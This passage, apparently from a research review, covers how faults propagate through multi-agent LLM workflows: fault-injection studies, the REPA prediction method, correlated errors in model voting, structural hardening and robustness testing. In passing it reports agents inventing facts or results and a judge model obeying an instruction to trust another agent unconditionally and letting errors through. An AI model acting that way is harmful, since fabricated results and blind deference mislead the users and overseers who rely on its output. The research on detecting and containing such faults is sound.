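Ro and colleagues found that the final node, whose output people are most likely to read, was the most vulnerable. The first node, whose output users rarely see, came second, and the middle nodes, which are usually hidden, were the least vulnerable. These results do not support a general rule that hidden nodes matter more, although first nodes fit it better than middle nodes do. An orchestrator can fit it too, because an error at the hub of a star can reach every other agent, as Xie and colleagues found.

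The rewriter in Nilayam and Nayak's study is the clearest measured case of a hidden step that strongly affects the next one. But Nilayam and Nayak chose the two systems because they were in commercial use, not as a representative sample of hidden nodes, and did not measure the effect on the accuracy of the final answer.

A node can have a large influence even if nobody sees its output, so developers shouldn't choose which nodes to test by visibility. This weaker version of the claim is easier to defend, and the cable system is enough to establish it, because its converter and writer are equally important.

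Hidden nodes might also do more damage because they fail more often, even if they have no more influence than visible ones. People may notice and fix a writer's mistakes sooner than a converter's, so the converter's faults could stay in the product longer. None of these studies compared how long faults last in visible and hidden nodes. To test this, researchers would have to record how often people or tests examine each node's output, and compare that with the node's fault rate and the drop in accuracy when it fails.

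## Predicting system failure from tests of single agents

A developer can inject a fault at each node in turn to measure how much harm it does, but has to rerun the rest of the workflow every time. Measuring how each agent responds to bad input and then calculating the effect on the whole system could take less compute.

Engineers have done this with ordinary software. *An Approach for Analysing the Propagation of Data Errors in Software* (Hiller, Jhumka and Suri, 2001) defines a module's "error permeability" as the probability that an error in a given input causes an error in a given output. Multiplying these probabilities along a path shows how easily errors travel along it, which helps engineers decide where to put checks.

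In November 2026, Yu, Lu and colleagues applied a similar idea to language-model agents in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. Their method, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), predicts how much the final text will change rather than the probability of an error.

### Adding up two paths

Suppose a researcher sends a report to two analysts, who both send their analyses to a writer. An experimenter puts a false statement into the report and compares every message with the corresponding message from a run without it. For each unit of change in the report, the first analyst's output changes by 0.8 and the second's by 0.6.

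The writer reads all of the first analysis but only an extract from the second. Its input therefore changes by 1.0 for each unit of change in the first analysis and by 0.6 for each unit in the second. The writer's output changes half as much as its input, so the gains from the two analysts to the final text are 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5 and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Multiplying along each path and adding the paths gives

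total gain = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.40 + 0.18 = 0.58.

If the report changes by 0.5 on REPA's scale from 0 to 1, the predicted change in the final text is 0.29.

Adding works for amounts of change but not for probabilities. If an error had a 0.40 chance of getting through on one path and an independent 0.18 chance on another, the chance of it getting through on at least one would be 1 − 0.60 × 0.82 = 0.51.

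The amounts by which errors change a result don't always add up. In a majority vote among three analysts, one wrong price doesn't affect the result, but two matching wrong prices determine it, so no fixed gain per analyst can describe both cases.

### From paired runs to a prediction

Yu and colleagues run each question twice with the same model and workflow, once normally and once with an injected error. If an agent acts several times, as in a debate, each call counts as a separate node, so any loop becomes a finite sequence of calls.

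A language model then compares the two versions of each node's input and output. It scores each difference from 0 to 1 in four categories: factual errors, hallucination (invented content), unfaithfulness to the source, and irrelevance to the task. Each node has four scores for its input and four for its output.

The researchers use these numbers to fit two matrices for each node:

x_in = A f,

x_out = M x_in.

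Here f lists the changes in everything that can reach the node, including the injected error and the outputs of earlier nodes. A describes how these changes combine in the node's input, and M describes how the node responds to that input. In the example, the writer's A contains 1.0 and 0.6, and its M is 0.5. With four categories, M can also capture how a factual error in the input leads to invented content in the output.

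For each matrix, the researchers choose the entries that minimise

sum of squared prediction errors + 0.1 × sum of squared entries,

with no negative entries allowed. The second term discourages large entries that the data do not support. Both fits use changes measured in real runs, so a poor fit at one node does not distort the fit at the next.

To predict a new case, REPA needs the measured change at the point where the error enters, but no measurements from later nodes. It goes through the nodes in order, using each predicted output to calculate the next input. For the whole system, this becomes

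ŷ = C(I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ)MBz.

The source change is z, and B assigns it to the inputs of the nodes that receive it. M now contains the responses of all the nodes. W contains the gain of every link, and W² covers paths of two links. L is the number of links in the longest path, and C selects the final output. Because the sum stops at L, it also works for a chain, where the long-run threshold for the spread of claims does not work.

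Prediction errors spread along the same paths. If the first analyst's output changes by 0.1 more than REPA predicts, the prediction for the final text will be 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 too low. The method can still rank cases correctly. If it predicts gains of 0.58 and 0.40 for two cases, and neither prediction is off by more than 0.05, the first case's actual gain must be larger.

### Better at ranking than at amounts

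The main test used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Three open Qwen models each ran six workflows: a chain, a parallel vote, a debate, a hierarchy, a mesh and a feedback loop with a fixed number of rounds.

Yu and colleagues compared REPA with simpler methods that predict the final change directly from the change at the source. The best of these, the direct fit, uses a single matrix for the whole workflow. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means a method ranked the test conditions in exactly the right order. The average error is the typical gap between the predicted and measured changes in the final output, on the scale from 0 to 1.

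| Model | Rank correlation, direct fit | Rank correlation, REPA | Average error, direct fit | Average error, REPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

REPA ranked the conditions much better than the direct fit did, but its errors in predicting the amount of change were only 0.02 to 0.03 smaller. A developer could use it to judge which of two faults would change the output more, but not to predict by how much.

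Some of REPA's advantage in ranking may come from information that the direct fit lacked. The direct fit used the same matrix whether the error entered at one agent or reached all of them, while REPA's calculation accounts for the entry point. Fitting a separate direct matrix for each entry point would make the comparison fairer.

The researchers also built a benchmark, ErrPropBench-10, with 1,500 questions in ten sets. Three sets come from existing collections of multi-step questions, including HotpotQA, and seven cover subjects such as DNA, blockchain and the Roman Empire. REPA's rank correlation averaged 0.81 but ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, and its average error ranged from 0.02 to 0.49.

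Good rankings did not guarantee accurate amounts. On photosynthesis, the rank correlation was 0.82 but the average error was 0.39. Predictions tended to be more accurate on subjects where the model answered more questions correctly. But Qwen2.5-14B answered 25% of the questions correctly on both DNA and the Roman Empire, and REPA's average errors on those subjects were 0.02 and 0.32, respectively.

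No one appears to have repeated these tests on other families of models.

### The same false input for every agent

Accuracy depended heavily on where the false information entered. Yu and colleagues gave the same factual error either to every agent that reads the shared input or to one agent. Averaged over the six workflows, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points, depending on the model, when all of these agents received the error, but by only about 2 to 4 points when one agent did.

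A stronger model did not remove the problem. Qwen3.5-122B was the most accurate of the three models in every workflow when the error was absent, but shared exposure still lowered its accuracy by 21 to 33 points. The size of the drop also depended on the workflow. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh (a retention of 0.21), but only from 34% to 28% in the feedback loop (0.82).

Exposing several agents to the same false statement can cause a common-cause failure, because it may leave no agent with the right information to correct or outvote the others. But it also puts false text in more places, which could do more harm even if the agents did not make the same mistake. Giving each agent a different false statement would help to separate these two effects.

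Testing the agents separately can miss a shared weakness of this kind. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, calculated the failure rate of a voting system from the results of its individual agents. Three models read the same saved web page about a chemical and listed its official hazard statements. A program then kept each statement that a majority had reported. The formula for the system is

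P(system fails) = v + (1 − v) × P(at least two agents fail),

where v is the probability that the voting step itself fails.

On chemicals with several hazard statements, GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69, and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in 30 of 70. If the two weaker models failed independently, both would fail in about three of the 70 runs (7/69 × 30/70 = 4.3%), but they never failed together.

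For the full mix of chemicals, the method predicted that the system would fail 3.6–6.2% of the time. An estimate from the voted answers gave 1.2–5.0%. The ranges overlap, but both came from the same runs, so this was a consistency check rather than a prediction of new results. The runs also covered only nine chemicals, and the failures clustered on a few of them. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted failures by chemical instead of by run, the predicted range widened to 4.8–40.7%.

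Voting did not clearly beat GPT-5-mini alone, whose estimated failure rate was 0.05% to 3.6%. The one wrong vote occurred after a call to Gemini failed. With only two agents left, a single omission was enough to remove a correct statement.

The method includes a term for shared causes of failure, but limits it to the failure rate of the best agent. Since GPT-5-mini rarely failed, setting the term to its maximum raised the top of the predicted range only from 6.2% to 7.2%. The web pages were sound, so the test did not cover an error that reaches all three models.

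### Finding and repairing the faulty agent

REPA has a separate calculation for tracing a fault back to its source. To test it, the researchers disabled an agent by telling it to write only a placeholder. A language model then checked whether each node's output contained any real content, and compared this with a healthy run. A node's score is

score = its own decline − the decline explained by the nodes it reads,

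with negative scores set to zero. The node with the highest score is the likely source.

Suppose the researcher and an analyst both produce nothing useful, so each has a decline of 1. If earlier tests gave the link between them a weight of 0.9, the researcher's failure explains 0.9 of the analyst's decline. The analyst scores 0.1 and the researcher scores 1, so the method picks the researcher.

On new questions with Qwen2.5-14B, REPA found the disabled node 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that used only each node's own change. The false positive rate fell from 23% to 5%. This was an easy version of the problem, because the disabled node was always first and its output was obviously empty.

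Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested a harder version, using failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best of their three automated methods identified the responsible agent with 53.5% accuracy. REPA's 77% isn't directly comparable, because REPA also had a healthy run as a reference.

REPA's result also provides little evidence about whether REPA can predict how errors spread, because the tracing calculation recorded only whether content was missing and did not use the four error scores or the matrices A and M.

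Yu and colleagues then tested whether the tracing method could identify a useful repair. They disabled one or two agents in each of the six workflows and let each repair method restore one agent's original prompt. The faults reduced accuracy from about 32% to 17%, and restoring the agent that REPA identified raised it to about 31%. This beat restoring a random agent, the last agent or the agent whose output had changed most.

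The experimenters already had a working prompt to restore, so they tested how to choose where to make a repair, but not how to design one. This could still help a developer whose workflow stopped working properly after an update, since the old version would provide both the healthy run and the prompt.

In a test with no injected error, the researchers also used REPA to choose one agent to receive extra documents retrieved for the question. Compared with no retrieval, this raised accuracy by an average of 19 points and used 16% more tokens. On all three models, it also beat giving the documents only to the first agents, and it used fewer tokens.

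Supplying the documents to every agent did not always improve accuracy, and the single-agent version used 55% to 60% as many tokens. Its accuracy was 4 points higher with Qwen3.5-122B, 2 points lower with Qwen3.5-9B, and lower by a larger margin with Qwen2.5-14B.

These results support giving documents to fewer agents, but they don't show how much REPA's choice of agent helped. That would require a comparison with choosing a random agent or the last one. In Bu and colleagues' mathematics pipeline, re-grounding one stage also provided most of the benefit, and choosing that stage required no fitted model.

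### What the scores measure

REPA's predictions depend on how well a language model can score changes in text. Yu and colleagues checked candidate scorers on 200 pairs of runs, using the average judgement of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 as the reference. They chose DeepSeek V4 Pro partly for its low cost. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the best candidates reached 0.87 for factual errors but only 0.60 for hallucination.

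The two reference models also agreed less with each other on hallucination (0.75) than on factual errors (0.93), so hallucination may be harder to judge. Even when language models agree closely, they could be making the same mistakes.

This check does not directly validate the scores behind REPA's predictions, because those scores came from an earlier method. In that method, the scorer was given a description of the intended error and told not to treat it as evidence. Some scores may therefore reflect the intended error more than its actual effect.

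Like Giloni and colleagues' CAIR, REPA measures change rather than harm, so even perfect scores would not give the probability of a wrong answer.

The amount of data needed is also uncertain. Yu and colleagues recommend about 100 paired measurements per agent. They repeatedly sampled from recorded runs and averaged each agent's responses. With 100 measurements, the spread of these averages was 19% to 24% of the spread with five. Nearly any average would behave this way, because its spread shrinks with the square root of the sample size, and √(5/100) = 0.22.

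That test also used a simple measure of how many sentences two texts share, not the fitted matrices, so it doesn't show that 100 measurements are enough to fit them. With four error categories, M alone has 16 entries per node. Collecting the data may be less work than it sounds, though, because one pair of runs provides a measurement for every agent that takes part.

### Testing agents outside the workflow

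REPA does not yet let a developer test agents separately and then predict how any combination of them will behave. Yu and colleagues fitted the matrices to each node within a particular workflow. They did not test whether measurements of an agent in a chain would predict its behaviour in a mesh.

Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, came closer to this by first measuring one agent outside the full system. The agent read answers from five others, some of which the researchers had pushed towards strongly accepting or rejecting a value such as self-discipline. They then fitted a straight line relating the agent's score to the average score of the others. A slope of 0.5 means that the agent's score moved half as far as that average. Across 56 values, the average slope was 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.41 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B.

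The slopes helped predict what happened in a larger system with several layers of five agents. The shift persisted through the layers for a value with a slope of 0.98 but faded quickly for one with a slope of 0.28. Multiplying the slope by itself for each layer gives the same pattern, with 94% of the shift left after three layers in the first case (0.98³) and 2% in the second (0.28³). But this test covered only three values, and agents in the larger system read five answers at a time, much as in the original test.

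*Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) also multiplies measured effects along a path, here the influence of one agent's preferred reasoning strategy on another's. In a chain of three agents running on DeepSeek-chat, the product was only 0.0126, so very little of the first agent's preference would reach the third. Like *ValueFlow*, the experiment measured preferences rather than wrong answers.

Predicting failure from the links alone would take even less work, because nobody would need to test the agents. Parks and Alharthi (2026) tried this in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, using Qwen2.5-7B agents linked in a chain, a star and a mesh. The agents had to keep three pieces of information up to date over 12 steps. One measure of the graph correctly ranked the three topologies by how much the final result changed when the experimenters altered the input. However, a random ranking of only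 three topologies would be right one time in six.

Another measure predicted that the chain would accumulate the least error, but the chain accumulated the most, about 1.7 times as much as the mesh and 1.8 times as much as the star. Parks and Alharthi attribute this to small mistakes that the agents made themselves. The chain passed each mistake on, while the star and mesh combined several answers at every step, which reduced the effect of individual mistakes.

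REPA's equations also leave out mistakes that agents make on their own. If the change at the source is zero, the predicted change at the end is zero too, even though an agent might misread a sound message.

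## Changing the structure compared with changing the model

Once developers know which node does the most damage, they can give it a better model or change the system around it. The argument for structural hardening is that some errors arise between nodes, where a better model may not help. If the converter in the cable-pricing system drops the words "two runs", the analysts can't recover them with a better model, but they can if they have access to the building plan.

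Meiklejohn (2026) similarly argues in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* that better prompts can fix badly specified roles, but that structural solutions are needed when agents misjudge what other agents need to know. Still, a better converter might drop the words less often, so the question is how much each kind of change helps.

### Lost and damaged messages

Zhou and colleagues compared changing the structure with changing the model on the same 1,408 cases with faults. Adding a branch to the chain to carry evidence straight to the final decision rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of the failed runs. Changing the model rescued only 0.2% to 4.5%, and these were mostly different runs.

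This test favours changing the structure, because the faults blocked or damaged messages, and no model can read evidence it never receives. The models were also fairly close in strength (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B), so the test doesn't show what a much stronger model would do.

The branch helped only when it bypassed the fault. When the final handoff was lost, the branch raised the success rate by about 66.5 points.

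### Fifteen faults in three systems

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of faults, injecting them by rewriting prompts, altering agents' outputs or interfering with message delivery.

| Where the fault lies | Faults |
|---|---|
| Planning and memory | A plan the agents can't carry out; missing key information; forgotten observations; an input too long for the model |
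| Reasoning | Invented content |
| Tool use | Wrong tool; wrong format; wrong values |
| Agents' roles | Unclear or overlapping roles; an instruction to trust other agents without checking |
| User's request | Conflicting requirements; vague requirements |
| Messages | Repeated messages; endless exchanges; messages to the wrong agents |

The study covered three systems with different kinds of tasks. MetaGPT, the simulated software company, wrote code and kept its messages in a shared pool that later agents could search. Camel's pair of agents shopped on a simulated website. Table-Critic answered questions about tables, using a judge that sent faulty answers back for correction. Each system ran on GPT-5 and on DeepSeek-V3, the weaker model.

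The table gives some of the robustness scores. Each score is the share of tasks the system could still solve with the fault, out of those it had solved without the fault.

| Fault | System | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan the agents can't carry out | MetaGPT | 43.8% | 55.9% |
| Invented content | MetaGPT | 23.3% | 45.3% |
| Unclear roles | Table-Critic | 91.1% | 79.3% |
| Instruction to trust other agents | Table-Critic | 70.6% | 6.3% |

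Jia and colleagues conclude that stronger models are not always more robust. In MetaGPT, GPT-5 handled bad plans and invented content better because it could compare what it received with earlier messages. In Table-Critic, the researchers told the judge to trust the other agent unconditionally, then inserted errors into that agent's reasoning. GPT-5 followed the instruction and let the errors through, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and caught them.

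That 64-point gap measures obedience to a bad instruction that few developers would give a judge. The smaller gap for unclear roles matters more for ordinary products, because developers can easily write overlapping role descriptions by mistake.

The evidence on structure is weaker than Jia and colleagues suggest. When key information was missing, MetaGPT scored over 90% and Camel about 67%, a difference they attribute to MetaGPT's message pool. When the agents couldn't carry out the plan, Table-Critic scored over 89% and MetaGPT as little as 43.8%. Jia and colleagues attribute this difference to Table-Critic's feedback loop, and claim in their abstract that such loops neutralise over 40% of the faults that make linear workflows collapse.

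But these comparisons are between systems that do different work. Missing information may do more harm in online shopping than in programming, and Camel solved only 33% to 38% of its tasks even without a fault. The researchers would have had to remove the pool from MetaGPT or the loop from Table-Critic to isolate the effect of either.

The loop also gave limited protection when the user's request was contradictory or vague. Table-Critic scored between 17% and 41% in these cases, probably because the judge had no better version of the request to check against.

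Ordinary code handled some faults without help from a model. MetaGPT's built-in filters caught every repeated or misdirected message, and the system scored over 93% on these faults.

### Fixed-format handoffs

A developer can also make handoffs more uniform. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested this in a pipeline where a planner proposes an answer, an executor works on it and a critic revises the result. In the "accountable" version, the system validates each output, passes it on in a fixed format and records every stage's answer. All three stages can read the question.

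The study tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 multiple-choice questions. (One section of the paper lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude Sonnet 4.) Compared with a simple pipeline, the accountable version raised accuracy by an average of 17.3 percentage points on Python questions, 4.4 on school and university exam questions, and 1.6 on logic questions. The largest gain was on the Python questions with Claude in all three roles, where accuracy rose from 61.4% to 97.6%.

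Most of that gain can't have come from the handoffs. The planner receives no handoff, yet Claude answered 96.1% of the Python questions correctly as a planner and only 53.5% when working alone. The pipeline may have given it different instructions, such as ones that left it more room to reason before answering.

Barrak also measured how often the later nodes repaired a wrong answer or harmed a right one.

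| Model | Executor repaired | Executor harmed | Critic repaired | Critic harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27% | 0.25% | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.01% | 0.25% | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% | 5.20% | 0.89% |

These rates appear to be shares of all the exam questions, including those where the previous node had made no mistake, which would help explain why they look so low. Claude's 10.01% as an executor matches 79 repairs in 789 answers. Its planners got about 161 of those answers wrong, so it repaired about half of the errors it received. The same calculation gives about 14% for Gemini and 8% for GPT-4o.

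The comparison between models is still not quite fair, because about two-thirds of the errors that reached Claude came from GPT-4o, the weakest planner, and these may have been easier to fix than the errors that reached Gemini.

### Checking the workflow before it runs

Some structural faults are visible before any model runs. Suppose a developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. Replies to urgent emails still go out, so a test that uses only urgent emails will pass.

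Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, use this example to introduce a program that reads the workflow graph from the developer's code. It works with four common frameworks and makes six checks:

- The workflow can reach every exit from the start.
- Every node the workflow can reach has a route to an exit.
- No node is a dead end, except an exit.
- Every link out of a router has a condition.
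- Every tool node names its tool.
- The workflow includes a step for human approval, if the developer's policy requires one.

When a check fails, the program shows a path that leads to the problem. A stricter version of the approval check makes sure that every path to a sensitive tool goes through a person first. Developers can also write rules about the order of steps.

The program found structural defects in 27% of the 18 workflows that Xavier and colleagues built themselves, and a missing approval step in 55%. These figures don't measure how common such defects are in real products. The checks took less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes, so they are fast enough to run after every change.

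Agentproof can't check whether a message is true or complete. It would pass the cable system with the wrong conversion factor. It would probably also pass the travel planner whose visa agent never receives information about the stopover, because both branches still lead to an exit.

### Routing around a degraded agent

An agent can get worse while the system is running, perhaps because a tool is failing or its model has changed, and still reply on time and in the right format. *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this a gray failure.

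In their system, neighbouring agents score every output from 0 to 1. If the score is low or the reviewer's repeated scores disagree, two reviewers discuss the output and replace it if necessary. The system also compares each agent's recent scores with those of healthy neighbours doing the same kind of work. If an agent's scores stay well below theirs, the system stops sending it tasks and tests it occasionally to see if it has recovered.

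In the main experiment, the researchers degraded two of six agents by replacing gpt-oss-120b with Llama-3.2-1B, a far smaller model. MeshHeal then solved 83.9% of the tasks, using 51,000 tokens per task. The best competing system, which votes over several parallel plans, solved 80.7% and used 115,000.

In a longer test, MeshHeal took an average of 8 tasks to isolate one degraded agent and 12 to isolate the other. After the researchers restored the original model, each agent took about 45 tasks to return to normal service.

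The faults were easy to notice because review scores averaged 0.89 for healthy agents' outputs and 0.08 for degraded agents' outputs. But MeshHeal also found both degraded agents, and isolated no healthy ones, when the replacement model was Gemma-3-4B, a less drastic downgrade.

Comparing agents with their neighbours can miss a fault that they all share. If all the agents run on one model and an update makes that model worse, no agent will fall behind the rest. MeshHeal's reviewers might still reject some bad outputs, but they would be running on the same degraded model.

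### Three copies of a node

Voting among several copies of a node has the same weakness. If three copies are each independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, as with the cable system's three analysts.

Now suppose about half of each copy's errors have a shared cause, such as a habit of misreading a certain kind of plan. This cause makes all three copies wrong 5% of the time. On the other tasks, each copy goes wrong independently 5% of the time. A single copy is still wrong on nearly 10% of tasks, but the majority is now wrong on

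0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³) = 5.7%,

which is twice as often as before. (The expression in brackets is the chance that at least two copies go wrong independently. The calculation assumes that copies with the same blind spot give the same wrong answer.)

| Copies | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.7% |
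| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |

With shared errors, extra copies can't bring the rate below 5%.

Researchers often express the loss as an effective number of votes. For n voters with an average correlation of ρ between their errors, it is

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives an example in which eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 count as 2.6 independent votes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for repeated answers from one model. By the same calculation, eight answers would count as only 1.7 independent votes even at the lower figure.

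Voting can still help when a model gives the right answer less than half the time. If its wrong answers are spread across many possibilities, the right answer can be the most common one.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of running the copies on different models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

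In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a similar pattern with much newer models. Each model judged which answer was better in each of 400 pairs from a standard test.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
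| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

If GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. It was right 93.3% of the time, little better than the models' average. On a second set of 300 pairs, about the safety of answers, the majority vote scored 68%, below the models' average of 71%.

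Shared difficulty doesn't seem to explain the correlation. On the first set, the average correlation among the six stronger models hardly changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for each pair's difficulty for the small open models.

The strong and weak models shared few errors, with an average correlation of only 0.07. Combining them gave the highest effective number of votes but not the most accurate majority vote on the first set, because the weaker models were wrong so often. The effective number of votes measures how much independent evidence a group provides, so it doesn't predict how accurate the group's decisions will be.

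Other tasks show the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that its panels' majority votes were 8 to 22 points less accurate than they would have been with independent voters.

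However, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports that the errors of its mixed committees differed enough for voting to work. Because the evidence is mixed, a developer needs to measure how correlated the models' errors are on the task in question and can't assume that models from three companies will err independently.

Using different models for the analysts would also leave the cable system exposed to converter errors. Letting one analyst read the plan would give the vote some independent information, but the other two could still outvote that analyst, so the system would need to treat the disagreement as a warning.

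### What each measure costs

The table compares the main structural measures. The studies used different tasks and faults, so their results don't rank the measures.

| Measure | Protects against | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-grounding | Errors that a node can correct from the original problem | Bu and colleagues: 28 to 47 more correct answers out of 120 with a fault | A longer prompt |
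| Second route for evidence | A fault on the usual route | Zhou and colleagues: 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs rescued | Extra messages |
| Fixed-format handoffs | Unclear handoffs | Barrak: average gains of 1.6 to 17.3 points, probably not all from the format | Extra text and logging |
| Claim lineage | False claims that agents repeat | Xie and colleagues: at least 89% of final results free of the claim | 21,000 to 58,000 tokens per usable result |
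| Checks at chosen nodes | Errors at the most influential nodes | Ro and colleagues: 18.3% higher accuracy, partly from a stronger model | Up to 53 times the cost of the output checked |
| Checking the graph | Dead ends and missing approval steps | Xavier and colleagues: defects found in workflows built for the test | Under a second |
| Isolating degraded agents | An agent that stays worse than its neighbours | Chen and colleagues: 83.9% accuracy, against 80.7% for the best competitor | 51,000 tokens per task |
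| Copies and a vote | Independent mistakes | Hossain and colleagues: 93.3% for three strong judges, against an average of 92% | One call per copy |

Re-grounding and graph checks are the easiest to justify, because they add little or no work for the models. The measures that add model calls have to prevent enough errors to be worth the money and time.

### The case for a better model or a single call

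One call to a strong model may make all these measures unnecessary. In Barrak's study, Gemini alone scored 92.4% on the exam questions, 99.2% on the Python questions and 84.5% on the logic questions. The best accountable pipelines scored 93.5%, 99.2% and 85.2%, so they answered three more exam questions and two more logic questions correctly. Barrak estimates that the accountable pipelines cost two to three times as much as simple single-model runs and took roughly 8 to 10 times as long.

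Bu and colleagues' pipelines didn't reliably beat a direct call either. The evidence therefore favours a single call for tasks that fit comfortably into one, but neither study covered work that has to be split up.

Another objection is that checkers make mistakes. Claude as a critic repaired 16 exam answers and spoiled 10. MeshHeal's reviewers did better in an audit of 64 answers, correcting 15 of the 32 wrong ones and spoiling only one of the 32 right ones. But at those rates, rewriting every answer would fix more answers than it spoiled only if more than one in sixteen were wrong to begin with. MeshHeal therefore rewrites only the outputs that score badly in review. For the same reason, a checker has to become more accurate as models improve to remain worth using.

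Checkers can do better when they have something reliable to check against, as Bu and colleagues' inspectors did when they could read the original problem. If a requirement is exact, ordinary code may be able to check it, as MetaGPT's message filters do.

Changing the topology may also achieve nothing. In Bu and colleagues' search, topologies chosen for robustness did no better than random ones. That is a good reason not to search blindly, but Zhou and colleagues' branch shows that a single link can help a great deal if it bypasses a likely fault.

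The most serious objection to hardening the structure is that better models may fix more errors by themselves. *Model Capability Dominates* gave each voter a different strategy for solving the problem, hoping to make the errors more independent. Changes to the prompts moved the score by at most about 2 points, while switching from gpt-oss-20b to gpt-oss-120b raised it from 31.0 to 39.3. GPT-5's better handling of invented content in MetaGPT also supports this objection.

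Better models help most when the node has the information it needs but using it is difficult. They help less when the information is missing, as Zhou and colleagues found when they blocked messages. Structural changes and better models can also work together. GPT-5 could check suspicious content in MetaGPT against the message pool, but Jia and colleagues found that a stronger model helped little in systems without one.

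None of these studies tested structural repairs on the strongest models of 2026. Jia and colleagues' best model was GPT-5, from 2025, and Chen and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b. Zhou and colleagues changed both the structure and the model under the same faults, but only with models well below the strongest. Hossain and colleagues tested much newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, but as judges choosing between two answers. No one appears to have measured how often such models make the same mistake as each other when they are nodes in a working pipeline.

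## What a robustness test of a deployed system has to measure

The effects of a fault vary so much between models, tasks and arrangements that published figures can't show how a particular product will behave. Its developer has to measure that by injecting faults into the product itself. The test has five steps:

1. List every node, including those that only convert, route or summarise.
2. Choose faults that are likely to occur at each node.
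3. Run each task with and without the fault.
4. Score the output of every later node as well as the final result.
5. Repeat the test after each change to the system.

### Listing the nodes

The design of the cable-pricing system has five nodes. A working version would also need a parser to read the building plan, and ordinary code to retry failed calls and deliver the quote. A robustness test has to cover these parts too, because a fault in any of them can change the result.

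*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026) describes a fault outside the agents in Who&When, the public collection of failed runs that Zhang and colleagues used to test methods for finding the faulty agent. The collection includes 58 runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents with an orchestrator. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and ended the run. In 25 of those, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A test that covered only the agents would have missed this fault.

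The list should record what each node receives, whether it can read the original request, and where its output goes. It should also show which nodes share a model, a tool or a source of data. The developer can then introduce the same fault in every node in such a group at once, since testing the three analysts one at a time would hide any weakness they share.

### Choosing faults from real failures

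Jia and colleagues' list of fifteen faults is a useful starting point, but a developer also needs to know which faults occur in practice. The product's own logs are the best source for this. For a new product, published records of failures can help.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) presents MAST, a well-known list of failure modes that covers problems in the system's specification, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of results. Its labels describe symptoms, such as "incorrect verification", so a developer can't tell from them which faults to inject in a test.

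*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* shows that failures with the same symptom can have different causes. The study applied MAST's labels to 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and traced each failure to its origin. The label "incorrect verification" fitted 44 runs. Of these failures, 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with an invented fact or result, six with a garbled handoff, and the other six with a misread observation or a defective brief. A developer who tested only for the effects of a careless checker would miss most of these causes.

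The table gives the origins of all 95 failures, with a similar fault that a developer could inject into the cable system.

| Origin of the failure | Runs | Similar fault in the cable system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 | The writer reports the lowest price instead of the majority price |
| Invented fact or result | 25 | The converter gives a length without reading the plan |
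| Misread or dropped observation | 10 | The converter omits "two runs" |
| Garbled handoff or poor coordination | 8 | An analyst receives instructions for another job |
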